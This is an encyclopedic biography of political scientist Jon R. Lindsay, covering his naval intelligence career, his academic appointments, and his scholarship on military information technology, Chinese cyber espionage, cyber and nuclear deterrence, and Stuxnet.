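# Jon R. Lindsay: career, collaborators and main works

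## What was Jon Lindsay's path from the Navy to Georgia Tech?

Jon R. Lindsay is an American political scientist who studies how armed forces and intelligence services use information technology. He served as an intelligence officer in the US Navy before becoming an academic, and is now an associate professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta. He has written three books, one with a co-author, and co-edited two more. They cover military computing, cyber conflict and deterrence, which means discouraging an opponent from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain.

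Readers today are most likely to meet Lindsay's name in arguments about artificial intelligence in war. He holds that "the more sophisticated the technology gets, the more important the people get," as he put it in the Munk School's *In Conversation with Jon Lindsay*, an interview about his first book. He returned to the point in March 2026, days after the United States had used AI to help choose targets in its attack on Iran. In an article for Georgia Tech's news site, *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), he wrote that digital systems "are only as good as the organizations that use them".

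Lindsay works in two academic fields, security studies and science and technology studies (STS). Security studies is the branch of political science that deals with war and the threat of it, including how militaries innovate and why some fight better than others. STS examines how people and technologies shape each other, often through close observation of scientists, engineers or office workers doing their jobs. Lindsay drew his questions from security studies and much of his method from STS. He came to both fairly late, after training in computer science and seven years of military service.

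### Stanford and active duty

On his CV of 1 February, Lindsay (2026) lists a BS in symbolic systems (1995) and an MS in computer science (1996), both from Stanford University. Symbolic systems is Stanford's programme on minds and machines, which combines computer science with linguistics, philosophy and psychology. The author note to Lindsay and Petersen (2012), in *Varieties of Insurgency and Counterinsurgency in Iraq, 2003–2009*, instead gives his first degree as a BA in cognitive science, a similar subject. In 1996 he worked as a teaching assistant for Stanford's introductory computer science course.

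He joined the Navy the same year and served on active duty until 2003 as an intelligence officer, a job that involves telling commanders what an enemy has, where it is and what the enemy may do with it. His CV lists only the branch, the job and the dates. According to the author note in Lindsay and Petersen, he worked in targeting (selecting and documenting what aircraft and missiles will strike), naval aviation, and Naval Special Warfare, which includes the Navy SEALs. Over his whole service, he was assigned to Europe, Latin America, Iraq and bases in the United States.

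Naples is the European assignment that matters for his later work. The Munk School's interviewer named Naples and Iraq as the two places behind his first book, *Information Technology and Military Power*. The book's web page connects his Navy experience with the Kosovo war of 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks. NATO's southern command, one of the headquarters that ran the air campaign, was then based in Naples. Neither the CV nor the book's page gives exact dates or a job title for this posting, and the posting alone does not show that he had any particular role in the bombing.

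### MIT and Iraq

The CV has no entry for the two years after Lindsay left active duty. From 2005 to 2014 he served part-time in the Naval Reserve as an Information Dominance Warfare Officer while he trained and worked as a scholar. The Navy coined that label around 2009 for a corps that combined its specialists in intelligence, code-breaking, computer networks and weather.

Lindsay received his doctorate in political science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2011. His adviser was Barry Posen, a leading scholar of military doctrine and grand strategy, so his training in security studies was conventional. But he also taught in MIT's STS programme, where he co-taught a course on war and technology in American history with Merritt Roe Smith, a historian of technology, in 2009 and was a teaching assistant for a course on science and public policy. In 2011 the Society for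 the History of Technology awarded him a prize for an article that grew out of this period, about pilots who wrote their own mission-planning software.

Lindsay was deployed to Iraq in the middle of this period. In *Target Practice*, Lindsay (2017) writes that he was mobilised from the Reserve and spent six months in 2007–08 with a special operations task force in the west of the country. The force had camps along the Euphrates in Anbar province, and Navy SEALs shaped its culture. Lindsay, by then a lieutenant commander, served on the headquarters staff as the "nonlethal effects officer". He was responsible for civil affairs projects, some intelligence activities and what the military called tribal engagement, which meant dealing with the sheikhs who decided Anbar's politics. He writes that he spent more of his time dealing with groups inside the task force, which he jokingly calls tribes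 as well.

Anbar had been among the most violent parts of Iraq. In 2006, according to a classified American assessment, coalition forces could no longer defeat the insurgency there militarily. But by the time of Lindsay's tour, violence had fallen to its lowest level since the war began, and people already disagreed about why. Lindsay addressed the question in a short policy paper for MIT's Center for International Studies in September 2008, and again in the case study with Roger Petersen, an MIT political scientist who studies rebellion and ethnic conflict.

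While working in the task force, Lindsay also collected material for his doctoral thesis. *Information Friction* (Lindsay, 2011) combines a participant-observation study of the task force, in which he recorded how others worked while taking part himself, with a historical study of the Battle of Britain. Ethnography of this kind was unusual in security studies, and he told the Munk School that the reasons were the difficulty of getting access, the ethics of belonging to the organisation under study, and the problem of classified information. His commission gave him access, but it did not solve the other two problems and probably made the ethical one harder.

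### San Diego

Short biographies of Lindsay tend to go straight from MIT to Toronto or skip his earlier university posts altogether, leaving out four productive years at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD). One example is *Jon R. Lindsay*, a profile from Georgia Tech's online master's programme in computer science.

Lindsay joined the Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, a University of California-wide research institute based at the San Diego campus, as a postdoctoral scholar in 2011. In 2013 he became an assistant research scientist there and an adjunct professor at UC San Diego's graduate school of international relations, now the School of Global Policy and Strategy. He taught strategic studies and comparative defence politics. UC San Diego noted at the time that he was still a reserve intelligence officer, with 17 years of experience.

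Lindsay's dissertation was about people working at computers in a headquarters. As a postdoctoral fellow in San Diego, he turned to international cybersecurity, particularly its effect on the military balance between the United States and China. Two colleagues at the university became his co-authors.

Tai Ming Cheung, who has directed the institute where Lindsay worked, is a professor at the School of Global Policy and Strategy and a specialist in China's defence industry and technology policy. In April 2012 Lindsay reported on a set of San Diego workshops about China and cybersecurity. A book followed in 2015, edited by Lindsay, Cheung and Derek Reveron, a scholar at the US Naval War College.

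Erik Gartzke, a political science professor at UCSD, studies why wars start and what prevents them, largely with statistics and formal models. He heads the university's Center for Peace and Security Studies. In 2013 he and Lindsay won a large Defense Department grant for research on deterrence, and they published their first joint article two years later. Gartzke is Lindsay's longest-running collaborator, and their most recent book together came out in 2024. Lindsay has also returned to San Diego twice as a visiting professor, in 2020–21 and 2023–24. On the second visit he taught a course called Cybersecurity and Secret Statecraft. "Secret statecraft" is his term for espionage, sabotage, subversion and other state activity that depends on deception, and it became the subtitle of his 2025 book.

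### Toronto

The University of Toronto hired him as an assistant professor in 2015. Three quarters of his post was in the Munk School of Global Affairs and Public Policy, which trains graduate students for careers in government and international organisations, and one quarter was in the political science department. *Jon Lindsay*, on the website Policy Forum, gives his title as Assistant Professor of Digital Media and Global Affairs, but his graduate courses covered global security, grand strategy, and intelligence and covert action. In the autumn of 2020 he also taught an undergraduate course on intelligence, disinformation and deception. The doctoral theses he supervised or examined there included Lennart Maschmeyer's, on subversion in cyber conflict, and the two later published together.

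In the academic year 2017–18, Lindsay ran the Trudeau Centre, home to Toronto's undergraduate programme in peace, conflict and justice. His CV lists him as "Director" under jobs but "Interim Director" under university service. The second title is probably more accurate, since the appointment lasted a single year.

At Toronto he also began working with Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the university's Rotman School of Management. Goldfarb studies how digital technology changes markets and co-wrote *Prediction Machines*, a widely read book on the economics of AI. The two published their first joint report on AI in war with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in November 2020, and a longer article in 2022.

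Lindsay's CV lists one government advisory role, with the US Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2019–20. Congress had created the commission to propose a national strategy against cyberattacks, and its members included serving legislators and senior officials.

### Georgia Tech

Lindsay's CV lists him as a tenured associate professor at Toronto in 2021–22 and at Georgia Tech from 2021. He does not explain the overlap. He may have spent his first year at Georgia Tech on leave from Toronto, as professors who move often do. That would fit the course dates in the CV, which lists his last Toronto courses in 2020 and his first Georgia Tech courses in 2022.

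Lindsay's present post is split between two Georgia Tech schools, with 60 per cent in the School of Cybersecurity and Privacy, part of the College of Computing, and 40 per cent in the Sam Nunn School of International Affairs. The cybersecurity school's website records a television appearance in *Associate Professor Jon Lindsay on CNN*. The Nunn School teaches international politics, with a strong interest in science and technology. When Lindsay spoke in the University of Toronto's *SRI Seminar Series* (2023), the organisers also listed a courtesy appointment in the School of Public Policy. Courtesy appointments are usually unpaid.

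In practice, Lindsay's work is divided between the two schools. He has sat on hiring committees in both, and the Georgia Tech theses he supervised or examined include one on techniques for analysing malware. He says in Georgia Tech's *Jon Lindsay* that he teaches a course on cyber warfare to computer science students, on campus and in the online master's programme, and seminars to international affairs students. The seminars have recently turned to AI. In 2025 he taught one on science, technology and national security, and in 2026 he taught one called Computer Science and International Affairs, on AI and national security policy.

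Since 2024 he has been an associate editor of *Security Studies*, one of the main journals in the first of his two fields, which had by then published four of his articles. In the second field, he has refereed manuscripts for *Technology and Culture* and for *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, which published his account of Anbar.

His position appears unchanged since he drew up the CV. Georgia Tech's faculty profile *Jon Lindsay*, dated 26 March 2026, still lists him as an associate professor and now includes AI policy among his research and teaching interests. His next book will also be about AI, according to a short Georgia Tech biography, and has the working title *The Odyssey of AI: The Wrath of Technology and the Return of Humanity*.

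## What did military service teach him about information technology?

As a naval officer, Lindsay used software that fellow officers had helped to design, and wrote some himself. He came to think that a computer system's value in war depends on the people who use it and how their organisation arranges their work. He developed the idea between 2006 and 2020, first in a study of pilots' mapping software, then in his doctoral thesis and finally in a book.

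### FalconView

Before a mission, military aircrew have to plot a route, calculate fuel, check the weather and study the threats along the way. They used to do this with paper charts, scissors and grease pencils, and some squadrons still did in the mid-1990s. In *War Upon the Map*, a working paper that preceded his prize-winning 2010 article, Lindsay (2006) traced how pilots automated this planning for themselves.

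In 1981 two Air Force captains, Jake Thorn and Jerry Fleming, were writing programs on a Radio Shack home computer. Two years later they and a colleague produced a flight-planning program called FPLAN, which spread between bases on floppy disks. The officers' wives typed in the navigation data for each update. The official system of 1986 was the size of a refrigerator and took four people to lift. Aircrew avoided it when they could, but it offered early digital maps, which personal computers at the time could not handle.

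Major Robert Sandford of the Air National Guard wanted those maps on an ordinary laptop. Guard units were a low priority for official equipment, so he found some unspent year-end money and took his idea to engineers. In 1993, long before Lindsay joined the university, Georgia Tech's research institute agreed to build the program, FalconView. F-16 pilots had a tested version by June 1994. Sandford, who still flew regularly, set the priorities and sometimes wrote working code to show the engineers what he meant. He limited the first version to the F-16 because the official programmes had tried to cover every kind of aircraft and did not work well for any of them.

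FalconView had an estimated 13,000 users by 1997. That year the Air Force fired the director of its official programme and told the programme to adopt the software. A year later the services began work on a replacement, the Joint Mission Planning System, which still had no certified operational version in early 2006. Lindsay put the cost of all versions of FalconView at about $20 million and expected the replacement to cost well over $1 billion in its first decade. The comparison favours FalconView because the new system had to do more, but Thorn, who had run the joint project for a time, thought FalconView's methods could have delivered everything in the new system for $200 million.

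Lindsay thought FalconView's real advantage was that its engineers talked to aircrew, often daily. In his view, the programme managers learned the wrong lesson by attributing its success to the cheap personal computers it ran on. The white paper *Department Of Defense Usage of FalconView™* similarly says that the Guard supplied only very general requirements and the developers worked out the rest with people who planned missions every day. FalconView also lasted longer than its rivals had intended. *The Bird’s Eye* (2014), from the research institute GTRI, announced upgrades for FalconView's twentieth anniversary.

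Lindsay tested a theory from business research by Eric von Hippel of MIT, who holds that whoever expects to gain most from an invention tends to make it. Most scholars of military innovation had instead assumed that contractors make the technology and that senior officers or civilian leaders drive the change. In von Hippel's theory, "lead users", who run into a need before others do, often invent first and share the result freely. The pilots fitted this description. But the armed forces can order an inventor to stop, they move officers to new jobs every couple of years, and they promote pilots for flying. FalconView survived because the Guard sheltered it from the regular Air Force and because full-time engineers, who stayed in their jobs, wrote the code. Lindsay concluded that military users can innovate, but that they need to be as inventive in dealing with the bureaucracy as they are with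 the software.

Lindsay had seen an invention fail because it lacked such protection. At a Navy air warfare centre in Nevada, he helped a junior officer improve Quiver, a database of targets and threats that supplied data to FalconView. The Navy's computer managers disliked Quiver but could not ban it, because it was technically only a Microsoft Access file. They decided to copy its features into an official system and wait for its supporters to change jobs. SEAL teams used a later version in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but it declined after becoming an official programme.

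This history gave Lindsay a reason to side with the users. He acknowledged that his interviews might favour FalconView, though several of the people he spoke to had also worked on the official systems. He also took the managers' worries seriously. Home-made programs often lacked documentation and could make a network less secure. Carnegie Mellon University reviewed FalconView for the Air Force centre responsible for the rival programme, and judged it well designed but too dependent on a few individuals.

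### The dissertation

In his thesis, Lindsay (2011) moved from how military people make software to what happens when they rely on it. He asked when information technology improves an organisation's performance in war and when it worsens it. He observed that armed forces that invest heavily in computers also tend to build larger headquarters and move people from combat to desk work.

He called the central problem "information friction", meaning the breakdowns and coordination struggles that make an organisation's picture of the world diverge from reality. He looked for its causes on the battlefield, in bureaucratic politics and in the way people and computers work together.

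Lindsay drew the idea from his fieldwork with the task force in Iraq. He added the Battle of Britain to see whether the idea held for a different enemy, organisation and technology. The task force had sophisticated networks but suffered high friction and performed poorly, while the British, with much simpler equipment, had less friction and achieved impressive results.

The two cases are good evidence that better equipment does not guarantee better performance. They are weaker evidence about what does, because they differ in so many ways that the results can't be attributed to any single difference. In his book, Lindsay tried to identify which differences matter.

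### *Information Technology and Military Power*

In the book, published in 2020, Lindsay attacks what he calls the technology theory of victory, the recurring belief that better information technology will win wars by itself. He finds it in American plans for an "electronic battlefield" in the 1970s and in Chinese writing on "informatization" in the 2000s. Its best-known form is the "revolution in military affairs" of the 1990s, when some American officers and analysts expected sensors, networks and precision weapons to "lift the fog of war".

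Lindsay focuses on information practice, meaning what people in an organisation do with information and information technology in their daily work. Headquarters staff know the battlefield through maps, databases and slides. They have to keep these consistent with what is happening outside, and friction builds up when they fail.

Grauer, Biddle and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable XII-9*, debated the book for H-Diplo, an online network for historians of diplomacy, and Lindsay restated his theory in reply. A military problem is constrained if it is well structured and changes little, and unconstrained if it is ambiguous and keeps shifting. An organisation's solution is institutionalised if everyone follows agreed, standard procedures, and organic if people improvise and adjust as they go. The combinations give four kinds of practice:

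| | Constrained problem | Unconstrained problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Institutionalised solution** | Managed practice: performance improves | Insulated practice: performance suffers |
| **Organic solution** | Problematic practice: performance suffers | Adaptive practice: performance improves |

FalconView is Lindsay's example of adaptive practice. In insulated practice, people keep following procedures that no longer suit the situation. In problematic practice, they improvise separately where one shared procedure would have worked better. The accidental American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 seems to be a case of problematic practice, since Lindsay blames it on uncoordinated work in a tightly constrained setting.

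No army can stay in managed practice permanently, because its opponent adapts. Suppose an army has efficient procedures for fighting an enemy it understands. The losing enemy has every reason to become harder to read, perhaps by dispersing or hiding among civilians. The army's procedures then no longer fit the enemy, and its practice becomes insulated. After enough bad surprises, its people start to improvise, and practice becomes adaptive. The enemy then settles on whichever methods served it best, which makes it more predictable. But the army's people keep improvising, and many of their changes now make things worse. Commanders respond to this problematic practice by standardising again. Lindsay expects information systems to become more complex as the cycle continues.

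Lindsay has less evidence for the whole cycle than for its parts. Myriam Dunn Cavelty, a security scholar at ETH Zürich and one of the H-Diplo reviewers, pointed out that each case mainly shows one kind of practice. American drone campaigns come closest to showing movement from one kind to another. The armed Predator drone began as a way around military bureaucracy, and loose coordination led to tragic errors. The Obama administration added layers of oversight, and the Trump administration then removed some of them. Civilian casualty rates rose afterward.

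### A good fit and a bad one

The Battle of Britain is Lindsay's model of managed practice. The Royal Air Force had a hard but clear task. It had to find German bombers approaching a known coastline and send fighters to meet them, and it had prepared for decades. Radar stations and about 1,000 observation posts reported to a central organisation, Fighter Command, whose staff turned the reports into a shared picture and directed the fighters. The Germans had the less constrained problem of bombing Britain into submission, and their air force suffered from bureaucratic troubles.

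Lindsay does not claim that information alone won the Battle of Britain. Many raids got through, and the British still needed large numbers of fighters. Audrey Kurth Cronin of American University, writing in Grauer and colleagues, thought the case did not fit with the book's three chapters on more recent American forces. She also thought psychology and politics affected the outcome as much as technology did.

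Anbar, the Iraqi province where Lindsay served, is his example of insulated practice. The problem there was unconstrained because American forces had to tell insurgents from allies in a tribal society where loyalties were complicated and could change. The task force relied on the settled habits of the Navy SEALs, who preferred "direct action", meaning raids to capture or kill insurgents, to "indirect action" such as negotiating with sheikhs.

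The unit's computers made those habits easier to keep. Analysts rotated out every six months, few spoke Arabic, and their reports contained misspelled names and left family connections unknown. They turned this material into tangled network charts that looked authoritative. Video links let headquarters watch raids live, but nobody gave the same attention to whether a raid had caught the right man. The official procedure was to find, fix and finish a target, then exploit and analyse what the unit had learned, but according to Lindsay it rarely took the last two steps. Nearby Marines used less technology and moved among the population, so they could check and correct their information as they went.

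Derek Reveron, who had earlier edited a book with Lindsay, doubted that this comparison was enough. He was one of three reviewers Grossman introduced in *Book Review* for the *Texas National Security Review* in 2022. He wanted a full chapter on conventional forces in the same area. He suggested that the task force may simply have been doing its share of a larger campaign, while the Marines and others handled the politics. He also asked why, if raids were the wrong approach to Anbar, Lindsay called that a failure of information practice when it could be a failure of strategy. Lindsay's scheme does not separate the two, even though a unit can have excellent information about the wrong targets.

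### Objections and replies

Stephen Biddle, a Columbia University scholar of military effectiveness who had spent time in headquarters in Iraq and Afghanistan, found Lindsay's account of Anbar convincing. But he could not tell whether the book's four cases were meant to test the theory or only to illustrate it. Dunn Cavelty added that Lindsay had chosen cases that fitted his categories. Lindsay answered that he had given up some precision to keep the book readable, and agreed that much testing remained.

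Biddle also asked how much information practice matters for winning, and whether it matters more than numbers, firepower, tactics or morale. Lindsay replied that it is necessary for all military performance but cannot explain victory on its own. Supplies, training and strategy all depend on information, so he would expect trouble in any of them to show up as information friction too. An army with bad practice can still win if its enemy is even unluckier.

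That is a fair answer, but it makes the theory hard to prove wrong. If nearly every cause of defeat also produces friction, we learn little about why an army lost by finding friction in it. Anbar presents the same difficulty with success, since violence there had already fallen sharply by the time Lindsay observed the task force. He was more confident of a narrower claim, that the more a military relies on information technology, the more its information practice matters.

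Dunn Cavelty's deeper objection was that Lindsay treats the outside world as something an organisation either sees correctly or gets wrong. Organisations also change the world they observe, and what they decide to collect shapes what they later find. Lindsay said he agreed completely. He had written in the Anbar chapter that "raw intelligence was cooked from the get-go", and had cited the same article that she did. He had kept the philosophy in the background for fear of losing readers like Biddle, who wanted clearer causes and effects. His reply shows he knew about the problem, but the two-by-two scheme still depends on separating problems from solutions.

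Cronin thought Lindsay used the term "revolution in military affairs" too loosely and was attacking an idea almost nobody still held. "Does anyone still believe that fantastical notion?" she asked. Lindsay accepted the first point. He had used the term as shorthand for a way of thinking that began before the 1990s and continued after them, and had chosen it because it was the most exaggerated example. He has the stronger argument on whether people still think this way. John Speed Meyers, reviewing the book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, observed that similar ideas were back in fashion, with artificial intelligence and quantum computing in place of the older networks.

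### The observer's own part

In his reply in Grauer and colleagues, Lindsay called ethnography, the method he had used in Iraq, excellent for building a theory but perhaps less suited to testing one, which controlled comparisons or statistics would do better. Ethnographers can gain some confidence when people with similar experience recognise what they describe, as Biddle did with Lindsay's account. But Biddle knew headquarters life, and a SEAL who had gone on the raids might have recognised less of it.

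Lindsay was surprised that no reviewer had asked about his bias. He had written FalconView extensions as an amateur, and his book is optimistic about users who write software. In Iraq he had been a "tech" staff officer responsible for indirect action in a unit run by "operators" who preferred direct action, and his book criticizes that unit. He did not say that these interests had produced his conclusions. He argued that a researcher cannot remove bias and should examine it openly, since it can reveal tensions that an outsider would miss. Bias is a greater problem for his account of Anbar than for his history of FalconView, which others can check against budgets, documents and the memories of rival developers.

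Lindsay recommends what he calls "adaptive management", in which people in the field can alter their tools and get enough central support to keep the results secure and compatible. He would place skilled programmers as close to operations as possible. Reveron, who had read Lindsay's field reports before the book appeared, had already helped with a similar effort, a Navy Reserve programme that recruited technically gifted people from across the country and trained them to join special operations task forces. The programme took many years and never fully met its goals, partly because it struggled to keep up with the skills needed in a fast-changing combat zone.

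## What has he argued about cyber conflict and deterrence, and with whom?

In Lindsay's work on military headquarters, an organisation's own people do most of the damage to its understanding of the world. After moving to San Diego in 2011, he began to study opponents who damage each other's understanding on purpose, by breaking into computer networks to spy, steal or sabotage. For more than a decade he has argued against the view, held by many American officials and scholars, that such attacks were easy to launch and hard to stop, and would let weak states hurt strong ones. He made this argument first in work on China, then in studies of deterrence with Erik Gartzke, and most recently in a book about deception.

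### China and stolen secrets

In the early 2010s, Western commentators commonly described Chinese cyber espionage as a major threat to their economies. Beijing saw the United States as the greater danger, because the Americans had so much influence over the internet and had shown that they would use cyber weapons. In *China and Cybersecurity*, Lindsay, Cheung and Reveron (2015) brought together Western and Chinese scholars to examine both complaints. The Chinese contributors wrote about subjects including privacy law and the prospects for international cooperation.

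In their own chapter, "From Espionage to Innovation", Lindsay and Tai Ming Cheung divided the path from theft to profit into acquisition, absorption and application. Hackers acquire a file by copying it. Engineers must then understand it well enough to work from it, and a company must apply what they have learned by making a product people will buy. Stolen drawings for a jet engine, for example, may give the exact shape of every turbine blade but leave out what the original factory learned over decades about casting the metal. The volume of stolen data is therefore a poor measure of what the thief has gained.

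Lindsay developed the point in *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity* (2015), an article in *International Security*. He doubted that China could then absorb much of what it stole, especially in the most advanced and profitable industries, where American firms led. A country that trains more engineers can make better use of what it steals, so his argument was more reassuring about the near future than about the long run.

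For each Chinese threat the article covered, Lindsay found a Chinese weakness and a Western advantage that the alarming accounts left out. He argued that the Chinese government had put political control of information ahead of technical security, which made its networks less efficient and easier for foreigners to enter. Its armed forces had ambitious doctrines for cyber warfare that they could not yet carry out.

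He adapted an idea from Cold War strategy, the stability-instability paradox, to explain why China and the United States kept provoking each other online without catastrophe. Rivals who know that a major war would ruin them both may feel safer provoking each other in small ways. Similarly, the two countries spied on each other every day but avoided attacks that could start a war or cut connections from which both profited. In *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat*, a Belfer Center summary for policymakers, Lindsay warned that inflated fears make miscalculation in a crisis more likely and invite Chinese retaliation against American companies.

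Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence, complained in *Response to Jon Lindsay* (2015) that Lindsay had looked almost exclusively at what one military might do to another, and had neglected the weakness of American civilian networks and what it meant for the country's power. Brenner also thought that Lindsay's conclusions might not hold in conflicts short of all-out war, which he expected to continue. *International Security* printed the letter with Lindsay's reply, under the title *Debating the Chinese Cyber Threat* (2015).

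Part of Brenner's objection is mistaken, because Lindsay's article dealt with espionage and censorship as well as military operations, and his use of the stability-instability paradox is entirely about conflict short of war. Brenner's point about civilian networks was stronger. In February 2024 American security agencies reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of energy, water and transport operators and kept their access to some victims for at least five years. No public evidence shows that China has used this access to cause damage, which is consistent with Lindsay's argument about restraint. But an American president might hesitate in a crisis over Taiwan because China could use it that way.

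### Deterrence with Erik Gartzke

In "Weaving Tangled Webs" (2015), their first joint article, Gartzke and Lindsay disputed the belief that cyberspace favours the attacker. They thought people had confused the ease of deceiving someone online with the ease of attacking. An intruder has to keep passing for a legitimate user or program. A complicated target offers more chances to make a mistake, and discovery can end the operation or provoke retaliation, so a careful attacker holds back.

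Defenders can use deception too. Some set up "honeypots", decoy computers that look valuable but contain nothing important. An intruder who enters one wastes time and reveals his methods to the defender. He may also steal false documents, and once he knows that defenders plant them, he has reason to doubt the real documents he steals elsewhere.

Gartzke and Lindsay therefore generally side with the sceptics about cyberwar, but they make an exception for nuclear weapons. Their paper *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016) examines attacks on nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, computers and communication links that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to the nuclear forces. They wrote it for a Stanford workshop, and the *Journal of Cybersecurity* published it in 2017.

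They start by distinguishing between using a weapon to win and using it to warn. A weapon can deter only an opponent who knows about it, yet most weapons work less well once the enemy knows enough to prepare. Nuclear weapons lose very little effectiveness when they are revealed, because no defence can reliably stop every missile and a single one can destroy a capital. The Soviet Union could therefore parade its missiles through Red Square and let satellites photograph its bases.

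Gartzke and Lindsay argue that a government can't describe a planned cyberattack precisely enough to be believed without also showing the target what to repair. A vague threat doesn't reveal the weakness, but the target can't tell it from a bluff. They call this the cyber commitment problem. Their example is Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. It took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it exploited within weeks of its discovery.

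Suppose a nuclear state has secretly gained the ability to disable its rival's command system, and the two countries get into a crisis. The attacker thinks it can prevent a nuclear strike, so it sees little reason to back down. It cannot reveal why it is confident, because the rival would then fix the vulnerability. The rival still believes its missiles will fire, so it stands firm too. Both governments are acting sensibly on what they know, but they disagree about who is stronger, and neither can correct the other. The secret capability therefore makes deterrence more likely to fail, even though the attacker developed it only in case that happened.

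A Cold War precedent was Canopy Wing, an American programme that, according to documents an East German intelligence officer obtained, included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to issue false orders in computer-simulated voices. Lindsay (2020) wrote in *Digital Strangelove* that the Soviets changed their communications procedures after a spy in NATO told them about the programme.

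What happens in a crisis depends on whether the attacker has really broken in, whether the target notices, and whether it can repair the damage. Gartzke and Lindsay set out the combinations roughly like this:

| What the target believes | No real break-in | Real break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Its systems are sound | Deterrence holds | High risk of war |
| It has found a break-in that it cannot repair | The rival can bluff, or the target may strike early | The attacker can demand concessions, or the target may strike early |
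| It has found and repaired a break-in | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

The danger is greatest between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The strong state has the skill to break in, and the weak state's arsenal is small enough to make trying to disable all of it tempting. The weak state is less likely to notice the intrusion, and it may rely on being more willing to take risks. American skill at hacking therefore becomes a liability in this kind of crisis.

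Gartzke and Lindsay present this as a small increase in an already tiny risk, which matters because the harm would be so large. Most states may also be unable to break into such systems. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, stressed how hard it would be to gain remote access to them and keep covert control of them.

Other scholars worried more that a government would discover a hack of its nuclear command system, panic and strike first. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested several of these ideas in a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state in a territorial dispute with an equally matched rival. The researchers randomly gave teams a way to hack the rival's nuclear command system, a vulnerability in their own, both or neither.

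Teams did not fire first out of fear of their own weakness, though some handed launch authority to lower commanders or relied on automation, which makes an accident more likely. The greater danger came from teams with access to the rival's system, who became overconfident and more willing to attack its nuclear forces. This supports Gartzke and Lindsay's account of the attacker. It is weaker evidence for their account of the victim, because the researchers told players about their own weakness, while Gartzke and Lindsay's worst case is a government unaware of its weakness.

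Lindsay has not called for a ban on these operations. He and Gartzke thought governments could hardly check whether others were obeying one. In *Digital Strangelove* he accepted that a government might reasonably want the option of using them in case deterrence fails, but asked leaders to weigh that benefit against the added risk that deterrence will fail. He also wanted nuclear states to advertise the backups in their own command systems, so that rivals would see less point in attacking those systems.

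Gartzke and Lindsay argue more broadly, in *Cross-Domain Deterrence*, a volume they edited in 2019, and *Elements of Deterrence*, which they wrote together in 2024, that different military means suit different political ends, so a government cannot replace one with another and expect the same result. Nuclear weapons and cyberattacks are an extreme example of this difference. Cross-domain deterrence is the use of one kind of means, such as ships, to discourage another kind of action, such as a cyberattack.

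Their work on sea power provides an example. A navy can move force to and from distant crises, which gives a government influence in many places, but an ally may wonder whether the ships will stay. Soldiers based on the ally's territory cannot leave so easily, so basing them there makes a government's promise to fight more convincing, but they are of little use anywhere else. A government that wants to deter more must therefore decide whom to deter and from what. This claim is easier to illustrate than to test, because governments choose their forces to suit the crisis. If they send ships mainly to disputes that matter less, sending ships will look like weak commitment whatever its real effect.

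The Pentagon paid for much of this research through the Minerva Initiative, its programme for university social science. In his CV, Lindsay lists three Minerva grants with Gartzke, totalling about $6.6 million: $5,235,843 for 2013–19, $237,691 for 2015–17 and $1,124,545 for 2021–24. He held a later grant of $2,142,703 with other colleagues, including Jacquelyn Schneider, who had led the wargame study. They planned to use wargames to study deterrence in space from 2023 to 2028, but the Pentagon terminated the grant in 2025 along with the rest of Minerva.

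### Secret statecraft

In earlier work with Gartzke, Lindsay used deception to explain why cyberattacks make poor threats. In *Age of Deception* (2025), he built a general theory on deception. He argues that cyber conflict is mostly secret statecraft in a new form, and that people misunderstand it when they treat it as war.

The book begins with the paradox that cooperation makes conflict possible. People connect their computers, follow common standards and install each other's software because they trust these things to mostly work as promised. Intruders exploit those connections and that trust. An office that trusted nobody would be hard for a spy to trick, but it would get very little done. Espionage therefore grows as the internet becomes more useful.

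Lindsay denies that attackers have a general advantage, because intruders also depend on complicated systems that they do not control, so they can deceive themselves or fall for a defender's tricks. In *The Fable of Dolos*, Lindsay (2025) illustrated the point with an Aesop fable in which Trickery copies a statue of Truth but runs out of clay for the feet. He wrote that an intrusion may start well but truth is sure to prevail in time. That is too confident, because researchers learn only about the intrusions that somebody discovered, and the most successful ones may never be found.

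Lindsay proposes a theory of intelligence performance, a counterpart to theories of how well armies fight, to explain why some operations do better than others. He argues that an intelligence service performs well if it can keep a secret channel into its target open. This requires a vulnerable institution to exploit and a clandestine organisation skilled enough to exploit it without being caught. As in his earlier work on information practice, performance depends on how well the organisation suits its surroundings.

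Bletchley Park, Britain's code-breaking centre in the Second World War, met both conditions. The German armed forces relied heavily on radio messages enciphered with the Enigma machine and kept trusting the machine. The British read many of the messages and kept this secret.

### Stuxnet, in 2013 and 2025

Stuxnet was part of Operation Olympic Games, a secret effort by American and Israeli intelligence agencies that reportedly began under George W. Bush and accelerated under Barack Obama. The malware reached computers at Iran's Natanz plant, which had no internet connection, and made centrifuges spin out of control while the instruments showed nothing wrong. Iranian managers did not know whether to blame bad parts, incompetence or sabotage, and they fired scientists. University College Cork's *The Story of the Secret Cyber Attack on Iran's Nuclear Sites* (2025) says the malware destroyed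 more than 1,000 centrifuges. Security researchers found it in 2010.

In "Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare" (2013), Lindsay argued that Stuxnet showed how limited cyber warfare was, while many commentators saw it as the start of a new kind of war. Two powerful states had attacked a weaker one, so the case didn't support the idea that cyber weapons help the weak. The attackers had needed years of preparation and detailed intelligence, so attacking was not easy. They had also worked in secret and limited the damage, which suggested that they still feared retaliation. Lindsay defended this sceptical position the following year in *A Cyber Disagreement*, an exchange with Lucas Kello, an Oxford scholar who had written of a "cyber revolution".

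Lindsay returned to the case in a 2025 article, "Stuxnet Revisited", and in the book's chapter "Stuxnet Reinterpreted as Secret Diplomacy". He now sees the operation as an option "between war and doing nothing". By helping to sabotage the Iranian programme, he argues, the United States gave Israel a reason to put off a preventive attack and encouraged Iran to negotiate.

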